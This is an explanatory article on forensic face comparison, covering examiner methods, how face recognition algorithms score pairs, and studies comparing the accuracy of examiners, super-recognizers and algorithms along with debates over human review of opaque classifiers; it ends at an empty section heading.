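# What forensic face comparison shows about expert review of opaque AI classifiers

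## How examiners and algorithms compare two faces

Forensic face comparison means deciding whether two images show the same person. One image, such as a frame from a security camera, usually comes from an event someone wants to explain, and the other shows a person whose identity is on file. Police forces, passport offices and border agencies all make these comparisons, and examiners sometimes testify about them in court. Face recognition algorithms do the same task but return only a number, whereas a trained examiner writes down the visible features behind an opinion.

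Researchers have given the same face comparison test to court examiners, faster-working reviewers, students and algorithms. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (University of New South Wales, 2018) briefly describes this work. Face comparison is therefore a good place to study what experts in any field add when they check the output of an opaque classifier, a system that sorts or scores cases without giving reasons a person can check. It can also help show whether expert and machine together get more or fewer answers right when the expert must give reasons that other people can see and dispute.

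*Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that can explain both methods. Examiners at border and immigration agencies in three countries received a reference photograph of person A, which the organizers had shrunk to 200 by 250 pixels, and two questioned photographs of person B. They had to judge whether A and B were the same person, which they were. A second comparison was between A and C, who were different people. Six examiners, with three to seventeen years of experience, did both comparisons.

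### The examiner's route

All three agencies used ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), a workflow that comes from fingerprint examination. According to the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), the US body that drafts and vets forensic standards, David Ashbaugh set out the workflow in articles in the early 1990s and the American fingerprint working group adopted it in 2002. The definitions of the steps used here come from OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022).

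Before the first step, a case manager opened the file, checked that the images were good enough to pass on, and set the order of work. They also removed contextual information so that the submitter's suspicions could not sway the examiner. One agency lacked the staff for this, and one of its examiners worked with full knowledge of the case. Dutot and colleagues concede that this falls short of accepted practice.

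In the analysis step, the examiner studies each image by itself and decides whether it shows enough to support a comparison. Most of the notes at this stage were about lighting and pose, with some on camera angle, age or expression. Two agencies analyzed all five photographs before comparing any of them. The other finished comparing A with B before looking closely at C. The group now advises against this order because an examiner who has just studied A may find A's features in the next face.

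Comparison comes next, and here the examiner uses morphological analysis: describing and comparing the visible features of the two faces one by one from a standard list. The list goes back to the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an international body of researchers and practitioners. Its guidance also shapes the training that the FBI gives to American police, as Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) note in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*. The standards publisher ASTM International issues the list as a formal standard. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2018) divides the face, head and neck into nineteen components, running from the top of the face to the bottom and in no order of importance. Each component breaks down into characteristics, and each characteristic into descriptors, the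 fine details that an examiner actually compares. The ear has close to twenty characteristics, of which these are a few:

| Component | Characteristic | Descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | Overall ear | Size, shape, angle |
| Ears | Tubercle (a small bump on the rim) | Size, shape, number |
| Ears | Tragus (the flap in front of the ear canal) | Size, shape, how far it sticks out |
| Ears | Lobe | Size, shape, attached or detached |

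An examiner comparing A with B would therefore record, for example, that both earlobes join the cheek without a notch and that both ears stick out to about the same extent, rather than writing "similar ears". Anyone with the photographs could then check these observations and disagree. OSAC also advises examiners against using ready-made types such as "round face" or "Roman nose", because different observers sort the same face into different types. It does not accept an overall impression of likeness as a method either, although everyone forms such impressions and some people are very good at it.

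Photo-anthropometry compares faces by measurement instead of description. An examiner might divide the distance between the eyes by the width of the mouth in each photograph and compare the ratios. OSAC rules the technique out for all casework. Such ratios depend on the camera's distance as well as the face. Suppose the tip of a nose is 12 cm closer to the lens than the ears are. In a photograph taken 50 cm from the nose, the ears are 62 cm away, so the nose appears 1.24 times too large relative to them. From three meters, the factor is only 1.04. The same person's nose therefore appears about a fifth larger relative to the ears in the closer photograph, even without any turn of the head or lens distortion. A fair measurement requires the focal length, the distance to the subject and matching conditions in both images, and security footage seldom provides any of these. OSAC cites studies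 from 2007 and 2011 to support its view that the technique gives inconsistent results and can mislead. The feature list includes "distance", but only as relative size judged by eye. OSAC also allows examiners to overlay images taken from the same viewpoint, but only as an aid to morphological analysis.

In the evaluation step, the examiner decides how much weight to give the observations. Two photographs of the same person can differ because the person has aged, gained weight or changed expression, and a likeness between two people may be a coincidence. OSAC used to offer separate guidance on this point in *Physical Stability of Facial Features of Adults* (2021). The exercise shows how much judgment the step involves. Three examiners marked the neck as dissimilar because B's was broader than A's, but attributed the difference to age and gave it little weight. The other three marked the neck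 as similar because of the Adam's apple and the muscles, and gave that little weight too. One examiner found the eyes dissimilar, while five found them similar. On facial marks, the six split evenly between "inconclusive" and "dissimilar". Yet all six reached the same correct opinion, at the same strength.

Dutot and colleagues take this as a sign of a robust process that can tolerate disagreement over details. They may be right, but the examiners' overall view of the two faces may have influenced their conclusions more than the item-by-item notes did. An exercise with six people from agencies that meet regularly to align their methods cannot show which explanation is correct.

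Under OSAC's definition of verification, a second examiner either reviews the first examiner's opinion or analyzes the images afresh. Only the fresh analysis gives a second opinion formed without knowledge of the first. In the exercise, two examiners at each agency worked through the whole case independently, and at one agency a case manager then did an administrative review of both results. That agency had included the test among its ordinary cases, and its examiners, who did not know it was a test, gave the same answers as everyone else.

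### The conclusion scale

Examiners do not normally answer yes or no. All three agencies used a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, and so did the researchers who put examiners and algorithms through the same test. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, describe the version used in that research, which practitioners helped to develop. In shortened form it runs:

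| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +3 | Strong support for one person |
| +2 | Support for one person |
| +1 | Some support for one person |
| 0 | No support either way |
| −1 | Some support for two people |
| −2 | Support for two people |
| −3 | Strong support for two people |

All six examiners rated A and B +2, and A and C −2. The organizers then showed them the original, sharper photographs. None of the examiners wanted to change their opinion, and they agreed that only a clearly resolved distinguishing feature, such as a facial mark, would have moved it to the top of the scale. This caution seems typical. In the data that Hahn, Tang and colleagues analyzed, examiners chose +2 for same-person pairs and −2 for different-person pairs more often than any other rating. The super-recognizers in this study, who had very high natural ability with faces but no forensic training, most often chose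 +3 and −3.

Two of the three agencies translate +2 as "moderate" support and the third as "strong" support, so examiners who agreed on the number would give a firmer statement to a court in one country than in another. No common scale exists yet. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Opinions* (2023) proposes five categories and permits finer steps only where research has shown that examiners can apply them accurately and reliably. It acknowledges that such research is limited, but its appendix includes a seven-level scale as an example. The guide also bars words such as "identification" and "exclusion" from the scale. An opinion in this system states how strongly the observations favor one account over the other. Many forensic scientists want to express that strength as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observations are if the images show one person than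 if they show two.

### Examiners, reviewers and their standards

OSAC distinguishes three levels of face comparison, which differ in rigor. An assessment is a quick comparison, such as a border officer checking a traveler against a passport photo, and often leaves no record. A review is more rigorous and serves mostly to produce leads for investigators or to manage identity records. An examination is the slowest and best documented, and is the level courts usually see. OSAC expects a second examiner to verify an examination, treats verification as optional in a review, and notes that it rarely happens in an assessment.

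The job titles follow roughly the same lines. A facial examiner makes slow, documented comparisons that may end up in court. A facial reviewer is trained to make quicker, less rigorous ones, for instance on visa applications. The International Association for Identification (IAI), a professional body for forensic practitioners, distinguishes the roles by the source of the images. Reviewers routinely look at the results of database searches, while examiners work on images from other sources, often of poor quality. On that definition, reviewers are the ones who routinely check an algorithm's suggestions, though their methods are less fully documented than examiners' methods. The IAI offers no certification for either role.

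The US standards behind the work are partly finished. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition on OSAC's registry of recommended standards on August 4, 2026. OSAC (2026) archived its older document on the stability of facial features at the same time. ASTM‌ also changed the feature list's title from "guide" to "practice" and made its rule firmer, so that examiners "shall" use the listed features whenever the image shows them, rather than "should" as in 2018.

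The methodology guide, which defines ACE-V and bans measurement, is still a draft. It has been on the registry as a proposed standard since December 2022, and OSAC encourages laboratories to follow it in the meantime. In late November 2026, the page of OSAC's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee* still listed it as a work item at ASTM and listed a separate guide to ACE-V for one-to-one examinations as under development. Both OSAC's draft and the ASTM work item, *New Guide for Facial Comparison*, exclude algorithms from their scope, so an examiner who receives a similarity score with the photographs will find no guidance there on what to do with it.

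### The algorithm's route

Suppose someone gives A and B to a face recognition algorithm. Dutot and colleagues tested only people, so the numbers from here on are invented.

The software checks the quality of each image and passes the face to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable settings. The network outputs a list of typically several hundred numbers. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) calls this list a template when a system stores it for later comparison. The other common name is "embedding". Training determines what each number stands for, and nobody decides this in advance.

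One well-known way to train such a network, introduced with a system called FaceNet, uses three photographs at a time: an anchor, a second photograph of the same person, and a photograph of somebody else. The computer turns all three into lists, works out how far apart the lists are, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = max(0, d(anchor, same person) − d(anchor, other person) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two lists. The penalty is zero only when the other person's list is farther from the anchor than the same person's list by at least the margin. If the same person's list is 0.9 from the anchor, the other person's is 1.0 and the margin is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, and training adjusts the network's settings slightly to reduce it. After enough adjustments, photographs of one person produce lists that are close together, even when the light or pose has changed, and photographs of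 different people produce lists that are far apart. Many later methods use angles between lists instead of distances, with the same aim.

Comparing two faces is then simple arithmetic. If every list has been scaled to length one, a common similarity score multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Three entries are enough to show it:

- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6, 0) give 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96.
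- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and C = (0, 0.6, 0.8) give 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48.

Identical lists would score 1. The score is not a probability, so 0.96 does not mean there is a 96 percent chance that A and B are the same person. The operator has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.7, the software reports a match for A and B but not for A and C, while with a threshold of 0.97 it would report no match for either pair.

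Kim and colleagues explain that the network blends all the visible cues, including scars, expression and age, into a single list, and that it is hard to work out afterwards which of them produced a match. This makes the network opaque even to an engineer with full access. The engineer could print A's list, look up every setting in the network and redo the calculation exactly, but could not point to the entry that stands for the ear lobe, because there is no reason to expect one. So the 0.96 comes with no reason that a second person could check against the photographs, and publishing the code would not supply one. An examiner's note that both lobes are attached may be mistaken, and it may not even be what persuaded the examiner, but it is a reason that someone else can recognize and dispute by looking at the two lobes.

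Algorithms use these scores for verification and identification. In verification, the software compares one pair of faces, as an airport gate does with a traveler's face and passport photo. In identification, it compares one face with every face in a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar ones. Some searches are designed on the assumption that the person is in the database, while others must also be able to return no candidates.

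A search of a large database is much more likely to produce a false match than a comparison of a single pair at the same threshold. Suppose that, at a given threshold, an algorithm wrongly matches one stranger in a million. In a search of 12.4 million faces, the size of a database that Kim and colleagues mention from US government tests, it would wrongly match about twelve strangers. These would be the strangers the algorithm rates as most similar to the person in the photograph, so a human who checks the candidate list faces harder pairs than if the faces were chosen at random.

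### Counting the errors

Both people and algorithms can make false matches, judging two different people to be the same person, and missed matches, judging two images of one person to show different people. An examiner can avoid both errors by answering 0, which favors neither conclusion, whereas software with a single threshold always returns either a match or a non-match.

An examiner might rate three same-person pairs +3, +2 and 0, and three different-person pairs +1, 0 and −2. If ratings of +1 or higher count as "same person" and lower ratings count as "different", the examiner has made one false match and missed one match. Raising the threshold to +2 removes the false match but leaves the missed one. Lowering it to 0 removes the missed match but results in two false matches. The errors change with the threshold even though the examiner's ability stays the same.

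Researchers therefore often use a measure that needs no line. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair has a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. To calculate it by hand, set each same-person rating against each different-person rating. A higher rating for the same-person pair earns one point and a tie earns half:

| | Different-person pair, +1 | Different-person pair, 0 | Different-person pair, −2 |
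|---|---|---|---|
| **Same-person pair, +3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Same-person pair, +2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Same-person pair, 0** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The total is 7.5 points out of a possible 9, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so researchers can compute it from an examiner's whole numbers or an algorithm's decimals and compare the two results directly.

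On a small test, a single pair can change the AUC considerably. The test that Hahn, Tang and colleagues analyzed had twelve same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs, which makes 96 comparisons between the two kinds of pair for each participant. A participant who rated one different-person pair above all twelve same-person pairs would get twelve of those comparisons wrong, which would lower their AUC by 0.125.

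The AUC also doesn't reflect what the ratings mean. An examiner who rated every same-person pair +3 and every different-person pair +2 would have a perfect AUC of 1.0, but would wrongly report support for a match on every different-person pair.

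## Four views of the expert reviewer's job

No standard specifies what an examiner should do with the algorithm's score of 0.96 for A and B. People who study or practice face comparison have proposed four approaches. The examiner could form an opinion from visible features and write down the reasons. They could rate the pair without seeing the score, and a computer could average the rating with the score. They could look at the score and then make the final decision, as many agencies require. Or the algorithm's result could stand unless there is good evidence that the examiner would improve on it. These proposals overlap in places, and some researchers have argued for more than one.

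### Reasons on the record

Forensic standards bodies want examiners to base their opinions on visible features and to keep a record that someone else can follow. OSAC recommends morphological analysis as the main method for every manual comparison, from a quick check at a border to an examination for court. It bases this recommendation mainly on practitioners' collective experience.

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Minimum Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2024) lists what the record must contain. Examiners note which features on the ASTM list they can see in each image, which scale they used, what opinion they reached and, where applicable, the reasons for it. The report names the person who verified the opinion or states that nobody did. It must also disclose any departure from procedure and any lack of published performance figures. If the case began with a database search, the file should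 include the algorithm's vendor and version, the number of candidates and the rank of the candidate being compared.

One argument for such a record is that it makes verification possible. OSAC traces this last step of ACE-V to Huber, an earlier writer on forensic method who held that scientists should conclude only what any other competent scientist could be expected to conclude. A second examiner can apply that test to each written observation. If the first examiner records only a +2, the second can agree or disagree but cannot find the step at which their judgments differ.

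The same notes give the opposing side something to challenge at trial. Phillips and Przybocki (2020), in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, point out that examiners who testify explain how they reached their conclusions, and expect that examiners will also have to explain what an algorithm contributed. A defense lawyer who reads that both earlobes are attached can enlarge the photograph and ask whether the examiner mistook a shadow for skin, but has no similar question to ask about an algorithm's score of 0.96. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, write that the legal system demands methods that are transparent, repeatable and validated as well as accurate.

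Consistency matters too, because the outcome for a suspect should not depend on which examiner handles the case. ASTM calls for consistent terminology and methods for this kind of comparison. The Danish National ID Centre goes further by using a data model to help the examiner choose a point on the conclusion scale. According to the European Association for Biometrics' *Forensic Facial Examination* (2022), the notice for a talk by Trine Edvardsen, the model accounts for image quality and the visibility of features, and is meant to limit subjective judgment. Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations* reports that a full comparison takes half a day and follows a double-blind procedure.

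Hahn and colleagues found that examiners' ratings agreed with each other more closely than those of super-recognizers, who were equally accurate. But the feature list may not be the reason. The researchers acknowledge that super-recognizers might have been more consistent on a scale of their own.

Finally, notes can help a laboratory learn from a mistake. If A and B turned out to be two people, a rating alone would show only that it was wrong. The notes might show that the examiner had seen B's broader neck and attributed it to age, and the laboratory could then warn its staff about that inference.

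### Independent ratings, averaged

P. Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Alice O'Toole of the University of Texas at Dallas and their colleagues have developed a method that requires no reasons. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues call it independent fusion in *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025). A person rates a pair of faces without seeing the machine's score, and the machine scores the same pair without the person's input. A computer then converts the machine's score to the person's scale and averages it with the person's rating.

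Suppose the machine's scores run from 0 to 1 and the human ratings from −3 to +3. The score of 0.96 for A and B becomes 2.76 on the human scale, and averaging it with an examiner's +2 gives 2.38. The score of 0.48 for A and C becomes −0.12, almost neutral. Averaging it with the examiner's −2 gives −1.06, so the combined score leans clearly toward two different people. A rating also reflects the examiner's confidence, so a hesitant −1 would have moved the result less.

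The case for averaging starts from the harm that errors do. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), by Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, opens by arguing that the highest possible accuracy can reduce errors with profound social and personal consequences. A well-written report does little to help an innocent person whom the police arrest after a false match, so if averaging prevents more false matches than careful documentation does, it protects more people.

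An agency can also measure accuracy. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop in Sydney where psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and practitioners agreed to define an expert as someone who consistently outperforms a suitable benchmark on tests that represent the work in question. Under this definition, training, seniority and the good opinion of colleagues do not count as evidence of expertise, and an algorithm or an untrained person can qualify. The group considered most existing proficiency tests inadequate for identifying experts. Many are easier than casework, and many mark answers against the participants' consensus instead of the truth.

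Averaging works when the examiner and the machine make different mistakes, because an error by one then only partly offsets a correct judgment by the other. The ratings must therefore be independent. An examiner who has seen the machine's score of 0.96 may drift toward it, and the average would then count that score twice.

Few agencies work this way. White and colleagues observe that the algorithm usually screens the cases first and people review what is left. For police searches, they suggest instead that the reviewer see a short list of candidates in random order and rate each one against the suspect. The system would then combine those ratings with the algorithm's scores. They add that nobody had tested the benefits in operational work.

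Averaging does not require reasons, but these researchers do not consider them worthless. Phillips also coauthored *Four Principles of Explainable AI*, whose first principle is that systems should supply evidence or a reason for every decision.

### A person makes the final decision

Much law and agency policy gives the final decision to a person who has seen the machine's result. The US Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), in its *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, cites a 2017 policy template from the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance, under which the candidates from a face search are not positive identifications and a trained person must review them. SWGDE treats the reviewer's own result as only an investigative lead and wants police to do other investigative work before arresting anyone. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding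 the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that guidelines from the European border agency Frontex require human oversight of automated face matching.

The main argument is about responsibility. An officer who detains a traveler has a name and a supervisor, and a court can ask the officer to justify the decision. Nobody can ask this of an algorithm. White and colleagues accept that the need for human review may not depend on whether people or machines are more accurate. The law may require it, and the public may expect someone to be able to explain the process. The argument would therefore hold even if the machine were better than every available reviewer.

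Its supporters also expect people to catch errors that look absurd to a human. Kokje and colleagues point out that even the best systems have trouble with poor images and bad lighting, and that people are needed to spot errors and settle inconclusive results. Phillips and Przybocki give the example of a system built for frontal photographs. It should not compare faces seen from other angles, but if it produces a score anyway, a reviewer can see at once that the images are unsuitable.

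A person may also know things that are not in the photographs. A detective might discover, for example, that the top candidate was in prison on the day of the robbery. But case managers try to keep this sort of information from forensic examiners because it can bias their comparisons. An agency can have one person compare the images without knowing the details of the case and another weigh the result against the other evidence. A single officer who does both jobs has the context but loses some protection against bias.

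A policy can require a human to make the final decision without requiring reasons, in which case a reviewer might comply just by pressing a "confirm" button. SWGDE's policy combines human control with a documented comparison, which it wants to include both a standardized scale and the observations behind the result.

### The machine's answer stands by default

Phillips and colleagues also supply the clearest version of a more restrictive approach. They argue that combining judgments helps only when the two judges are about equally accurate, which they call the proximal accuracy rule. Earlier research on visual perception and on doctors' diagnoses of breast and skin cancer had reached similar conclusions about pairs of people. For a person and a machine, they turn the rule into a simple procedure:

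- If the reviewer's AUC is within a set distance of the machine's AUC, average the two judgments.
- Otherwise, accept the machine's answer.

A simple average gives the reviewer half the weight. In the extreme case where the machine is nearly always right and the reviewer is close to guessing, half of the combined judgment is noise. A reviewer who is only somewhat worse than the machine may still help by making different mistakes, so the rule does not require reviewers to beat the machine. Phillips and colleagues stress this point and present the rule as a way to keep people meaningfully involved.

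Instead of selecting reviewers, an agency could select the cases they review. Automated passport gates already do something like this. White and colleagues describe gates that admit a traveler whose score is above the threshold and send anyone below it to an officer. A low score shows that the machine could not confirm the match, but not that the officer will do better, and White and colleagues report that border agents have performed no better than students in tests. The gate also admits an impostor who looks enough like the passport photograph, without an officer seeing the case. To meet the standard of this approach, the operator would need evidence that officers improve decisions in the cases they receive.

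The strongest practical argument for selective review is that expert attention is scarce. White and colleagues explain that face recognition has increased human work because it makes possible searches that nobody could have done by hand. Better algorithms leave people with fewer but harder cases. Reviewing everything would give the best examiners less time for each case and bring in weaker reviewers whose changes could make the results worse. Selective review is at least as accurate as the machine alone, provided that past test scores are a good guide to how each reviewer will perform on real cases.

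### Being right and being answerable

These arguments concern two different goals. The first is accuracy, which researchers can measure over many pairs whose answers they know. The second is accountability, which means that someone can explain a particular decision, answer questions about it and correct it if it was wrong.

Phillips and Przybocki treat the accuracy of a decision and the accuracy of its explanation as independent. A system can identify a car correctly and produce the plausible explanation that it has four wheels and is the right size, when the system actually matched the picture to a model of car in its training data. A system can also make a mistake and produce an accurate explanation of how it went wrong.

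How much explanation is enough depends on who is asking. According to the same paper, a police officer dealing with a crime in progress needs little beyond the match itself, while a detective needs enough to support an arrest. A jury may want to know in plain terms how the system performs in similar situations. A convicted person preparing an appeal may want to examine every detail.

A reviewer can also be responsible for a decision without being able to give reasons for it. The officer who presses "confirm", for example, may be unable to say why the faces match. With an averaged rating, the agency can describe exactly how it reached 2.38 but cannot give a visible feature as the reason, though it could still publish the method's error rates. White and colleagues propose a new specialist, a face identification system analyst, who would test the whole system and explain how it reaches decisions.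 The public could then judge the system's record, but a defendant would still not learn what in the two photographs counted against them.

The two aims conflict in Australian evidence law. Section 79 of the Uniform Evidence Act defines an expert as a person with "specialised knowledge" based on "training, study or experience". White and colleagues read this as excluding people whose skill is natural. A super-recognizer could therefore be unable to give expert evidence about A and B, while a less accurate person with the right training could testify. If the court wants the judgment most likely to be correct, it should hear the super-recognizer.

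One reasonable defense of the rule is that a trained witness can describe a method, and the other side can ask whether the witness followed it. A super-recognizer may be able to say only that the faces look the same. White and colleagues would answer that a record of test results is also open to challenge, and is better evidence of skill than a training certificate. They are right about skill, but a test record shows only how often the witness is correct in general, so it gives the defendant nothing to dispute about the particular faces in the case.

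### Where the views part

How much accuracy a court should give up for an explanation is partly a question of values. But the four approaches also depend on testable claims, and they differ on five of them.

The most basic question is whether experts know something the machine does not. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, found that human experts and neural networks disagreed about which faces were similar. Each may pick up information the other misses, but disagreement alone does not show this, because a person who guesses will also disagree with the machine.

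It is also unclear whether examiners are accurate because they compare features. Their accuracy might instead come from natural talent, motivation or the time they spend on each case. White and colleagues found no direct evidence that training or experience improves accuracy, although they think some of what examiners learn probably helps.

Even if the method works, the examiner's written reasons may not be the ones that led to the opinion. Phillips and Przybocki cite research in which people did not know which facial features were critical to recognizing a person. If the examiner relied on an overall impression of the faces, disproving one of the written notes might not affect the real basis for the opinion.

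The fourth disagreement is about whether a reviewer who has seen the machine's answer can still judge independently. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people took the answer into account even after the researchers told them to ignore it. If this is common, a human check provides less protection than it appears to.

The last question is whether explanations help the reviewer. Some software can highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a machine's decision. Highlighting might help a reviewer notice that the machine relied on a shadow, or it might only make a wrong answer more convincing.

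The table gives the prediction that best fits each approach. Where an approach's supporters have not addressed a point directly, the entry follows from the rest of their argument.

| Disputed point | Reasons on the record | Independent averaging | Person decides | Machine by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts know something the machine does not? | Yes, and they can point to it | Yes, enough to improve the average | Yes, enough to catch obvious errors | Only some experts, or in some cases |
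| Does comparing features cause accuracy? | Yes | It may, but other methods can work as well | It may, but common sense also catches errors | Not enough to justify reviewing every case |
| Are the written reasons the real ones? | Yes, or close enough to test the opinion | They need not be | Close enough to justify the decision | They need not be |
| Does seeing the answer spoil independence? | Yes, as other background information can | Yes | Too little to cancel the benefit | Yes, for many reviewers |
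| Do explanations help? | Yes, if they refer to visible features | Not if they reveal the machine's answer before the rating | Yes, by exposing the machine's mistakes | Only where tests show a gain |

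## How accurate examiners, untrained people and algorithms are

Each of the four approaches rests on an assumption about how accurate examiners and algorithms are on their own. Psychologists knew that untrained people misjudge 20 to 30 percent of pairs of unfamiliar faces, even when both photographs are good and were taken on the same day. But for a long time, only a few small studies had looked at the examiners whose opinions are used in court.

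### Thirty seconds per pair

The first broad test of examiners took place in May 2014 at the FBI academy in Virginia, during a meeting of FISWG, the group behind the feature list. *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison* (White, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reports results for 27 attendees who regularly compared faces at work and had about seven years' experience on average. Another 14 attendees were managers, technical experts or administrators who did no comparisons themselves. They were a good control group because they knew how examiners train and were interested in the subject. Thirty-two students in Sydney took the same tests.

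In the main test, participants saw 84 pairs of faces for up to 30 seconds each and rated how sure they were that both images showed the same person. The examiners' average AUC was about 0.94. The researchers had to average the ratings of two controls or four students to match one examiner. Examiners still got about 7 percent of the pairs wrong, but they didn't have the time or tools they have at work.

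Participants also saw the pairs for only two seconds each. At that speed the examiners did no better than the controls, but with 30 seconds they outperformed them, and their lead over the students grew. Everyone did the two-second test first and saw the same pairs again about an hour later, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the pairs twice. Repetition would explain the examiners' larger gain only if it helped them more than it helped the others.

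Towler and colleagues later gave the test to seven super-recognizers, who were already very accurate after two seconds. Super-recognizers and examiners therefore seem to reach similar accuracy in different ways.

When faces were shown upside down, students lost the most accuracy, significantly more than examiners. White and colleagues had expected examiners to lose the most, since psychologists have long treated the size of this drop as a sign of expertise with faces. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognize, more so than for other objects. The examiners' skill apparently depends less than ordinary face recognition on seeing the face the right way up. Attention to separate features could explain this, but the test recorded only ratings, not how people reached them.

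The researchers acknowledge that the examiners may also have done better partly because they were more motivated. Motivation probably doesn't explain all of their lead, because police and passport officers also had good reason to do well but did no better than students in earlier tests.

### Three months for twenty pairs

Examiners normally take longer than 30 seconds to compare two faces. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* reports the results of the next large test. The researchers asked examiners beforehand how much they would be willing to do, and they agreed to twenty pairs in three months. The examiners, who came from five continents, and the reviewers downloaded the images and compared them in their own laboratories with their usual methods. Super-recognizers and fingerprint examiners also had three months and could use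 whatever software was on their computers. Students saw the pairs one at a time in a single session, with no time limit and no tools.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share above the 95th percentile of students | Share more accurate than the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 35% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 13% |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 23% |
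| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | – |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – | – |

Four neural networks scored the same pairs. The oldest, from 2015, had an AUC of 0.68, the same as the median student. One from 2016 reached 0.76, and two from 2017 reached 0.85 and 0.96. The best network's score was slightly above that of a typical examiner.

Individual accuracy varied very widely within the groups. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students included someone with a perfect score. A court can therefore infer fairly little about a witness's accuracy just from knowing that the witness is a facial examiner.

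The test was also small, with only 96 comparisons behind each AUC. The gap between the best algorithm's 0.96 and the median examiner's 0.93 is therefore about three comparisons. The result is good evidence that the algorithm performed in the same range as examiners, but not that it was better than the typical examiner.

The differences among the three specialist groups were not statistically significant either, but with only thirteen super-recognizers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence that the specialists were more accurate than fingerprint examiners and students is much stronger.

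Fingerprint examiners are a better comparison group than students for judging what facial examiners know about faces. The students had less time, no tools and probably less reason to care. The fingerprint examiners had three months, forensic training and professional experience of careful comparison, yet their median was only 0.76. Patience and forensic habits alone are therefore unlikely to explain the facial examiners' median of 0.93.

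### How the choice of pairs and people affects the results

The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs. They started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people at the University of Notre Dame, taken with a good camera that the people roughly faced. Twelve of the twenty pairs came from a pool that was difficult both for the best algorithms of 2006 and for the better students in earlier experiments. The other eight came from a pool on which the 2006 algorithms had failed completely, giving lower similarity scores to the same-person pairs than to the different-person pairs. The researchers then sorted the candidates by difficulty, using the errors of the examiners tested in 2014.

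An AUC of 0.93 on such pairs does not estimate accuracy in everyday casework. On easier pairs everyone would do better, and the groups would be closer together. It is less clear whether the selection favored people or machines. It put people at a disadvantage by using pairs that people had got wrong. It also used pairs that the 2006 algorithms had got wrong, which put later algorithms at a disadvantage to the extent that they shared the same weaknesses. That disadvantage was evidently small by 2017, since the best network scored 0.96.

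The earlier study is more vulnerable to this objection. An algorithm scored only 0.69 on its 84 pairs, but the researchers had drawn them from photographs on which leading algorithms had done only moderately well or badly. In another of its tests, the software had got every pair wrong, and people could judge by the body as well as the face. If a test consists of one algorithm's failures, almost any judge who works differently from that algorithm will look like a valuable check on it. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, add that the main 2014 test relied on computer vision methods that deep learning has since replaced.

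According to Hahn and colleagues, the researchers recruited volunteer examiners for the three-month study by emailing the people who write the profession's standards, at FISWG and OSAC's facial identification subcommittee. Examiners who doubt their ability, or whose employers will not give them time for research, are less likely to reply. The results therefore probably overstate the accuracy of the profession as a whole, which makes the low scores of some participants more worrying.

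Training is also hard to separate from talent, because people who are good with faces may be more likely to become examiners and to stay in the job. The untrained super-recognizers in the three-month study show that high accuracy does not require forensic training. However, Ramon and Vowels object that the study accepted people who had scored above average on any one of the tests in the research literature, some of which are undemanding. If so, super-recognizers selected more strictly might have a higher median than this group's 0.83.

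Ramon and Vowels' own study used a stricter definition of super-recognizers and real police images. The Berlin police invited all of their nearly 18,000 officers to take part, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five subtests based on police work. Sixty-eight met the laboratory criteria for super-recognizers. In the police subtests, the wrong answers were faces that an open-source algorithm had wrongly matched to the target, so officers could do well only by avoiding that algorithm's errors.

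The 68 super-recognizers outperformed the others on all five subtests, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations on four of them and by 1.3 on the last and hardest. But some officers who did not meet the laboratory criteria also did extremely well. When the researchers used the police scores to predict who had qualified as a super-recognizer, the predictions had a balanced accuracy of only 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agency could use the laboratory tests to assemble a strong team, but it would overlook some of its best people.

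The analysis covers only about 1.5 percent of the force. Ramon helped develop the police test and advises the Berlin police. The study did not include a group of forensic examiners, so it cannot show which kind of expert is better with real police images.

### Errors made with confidence

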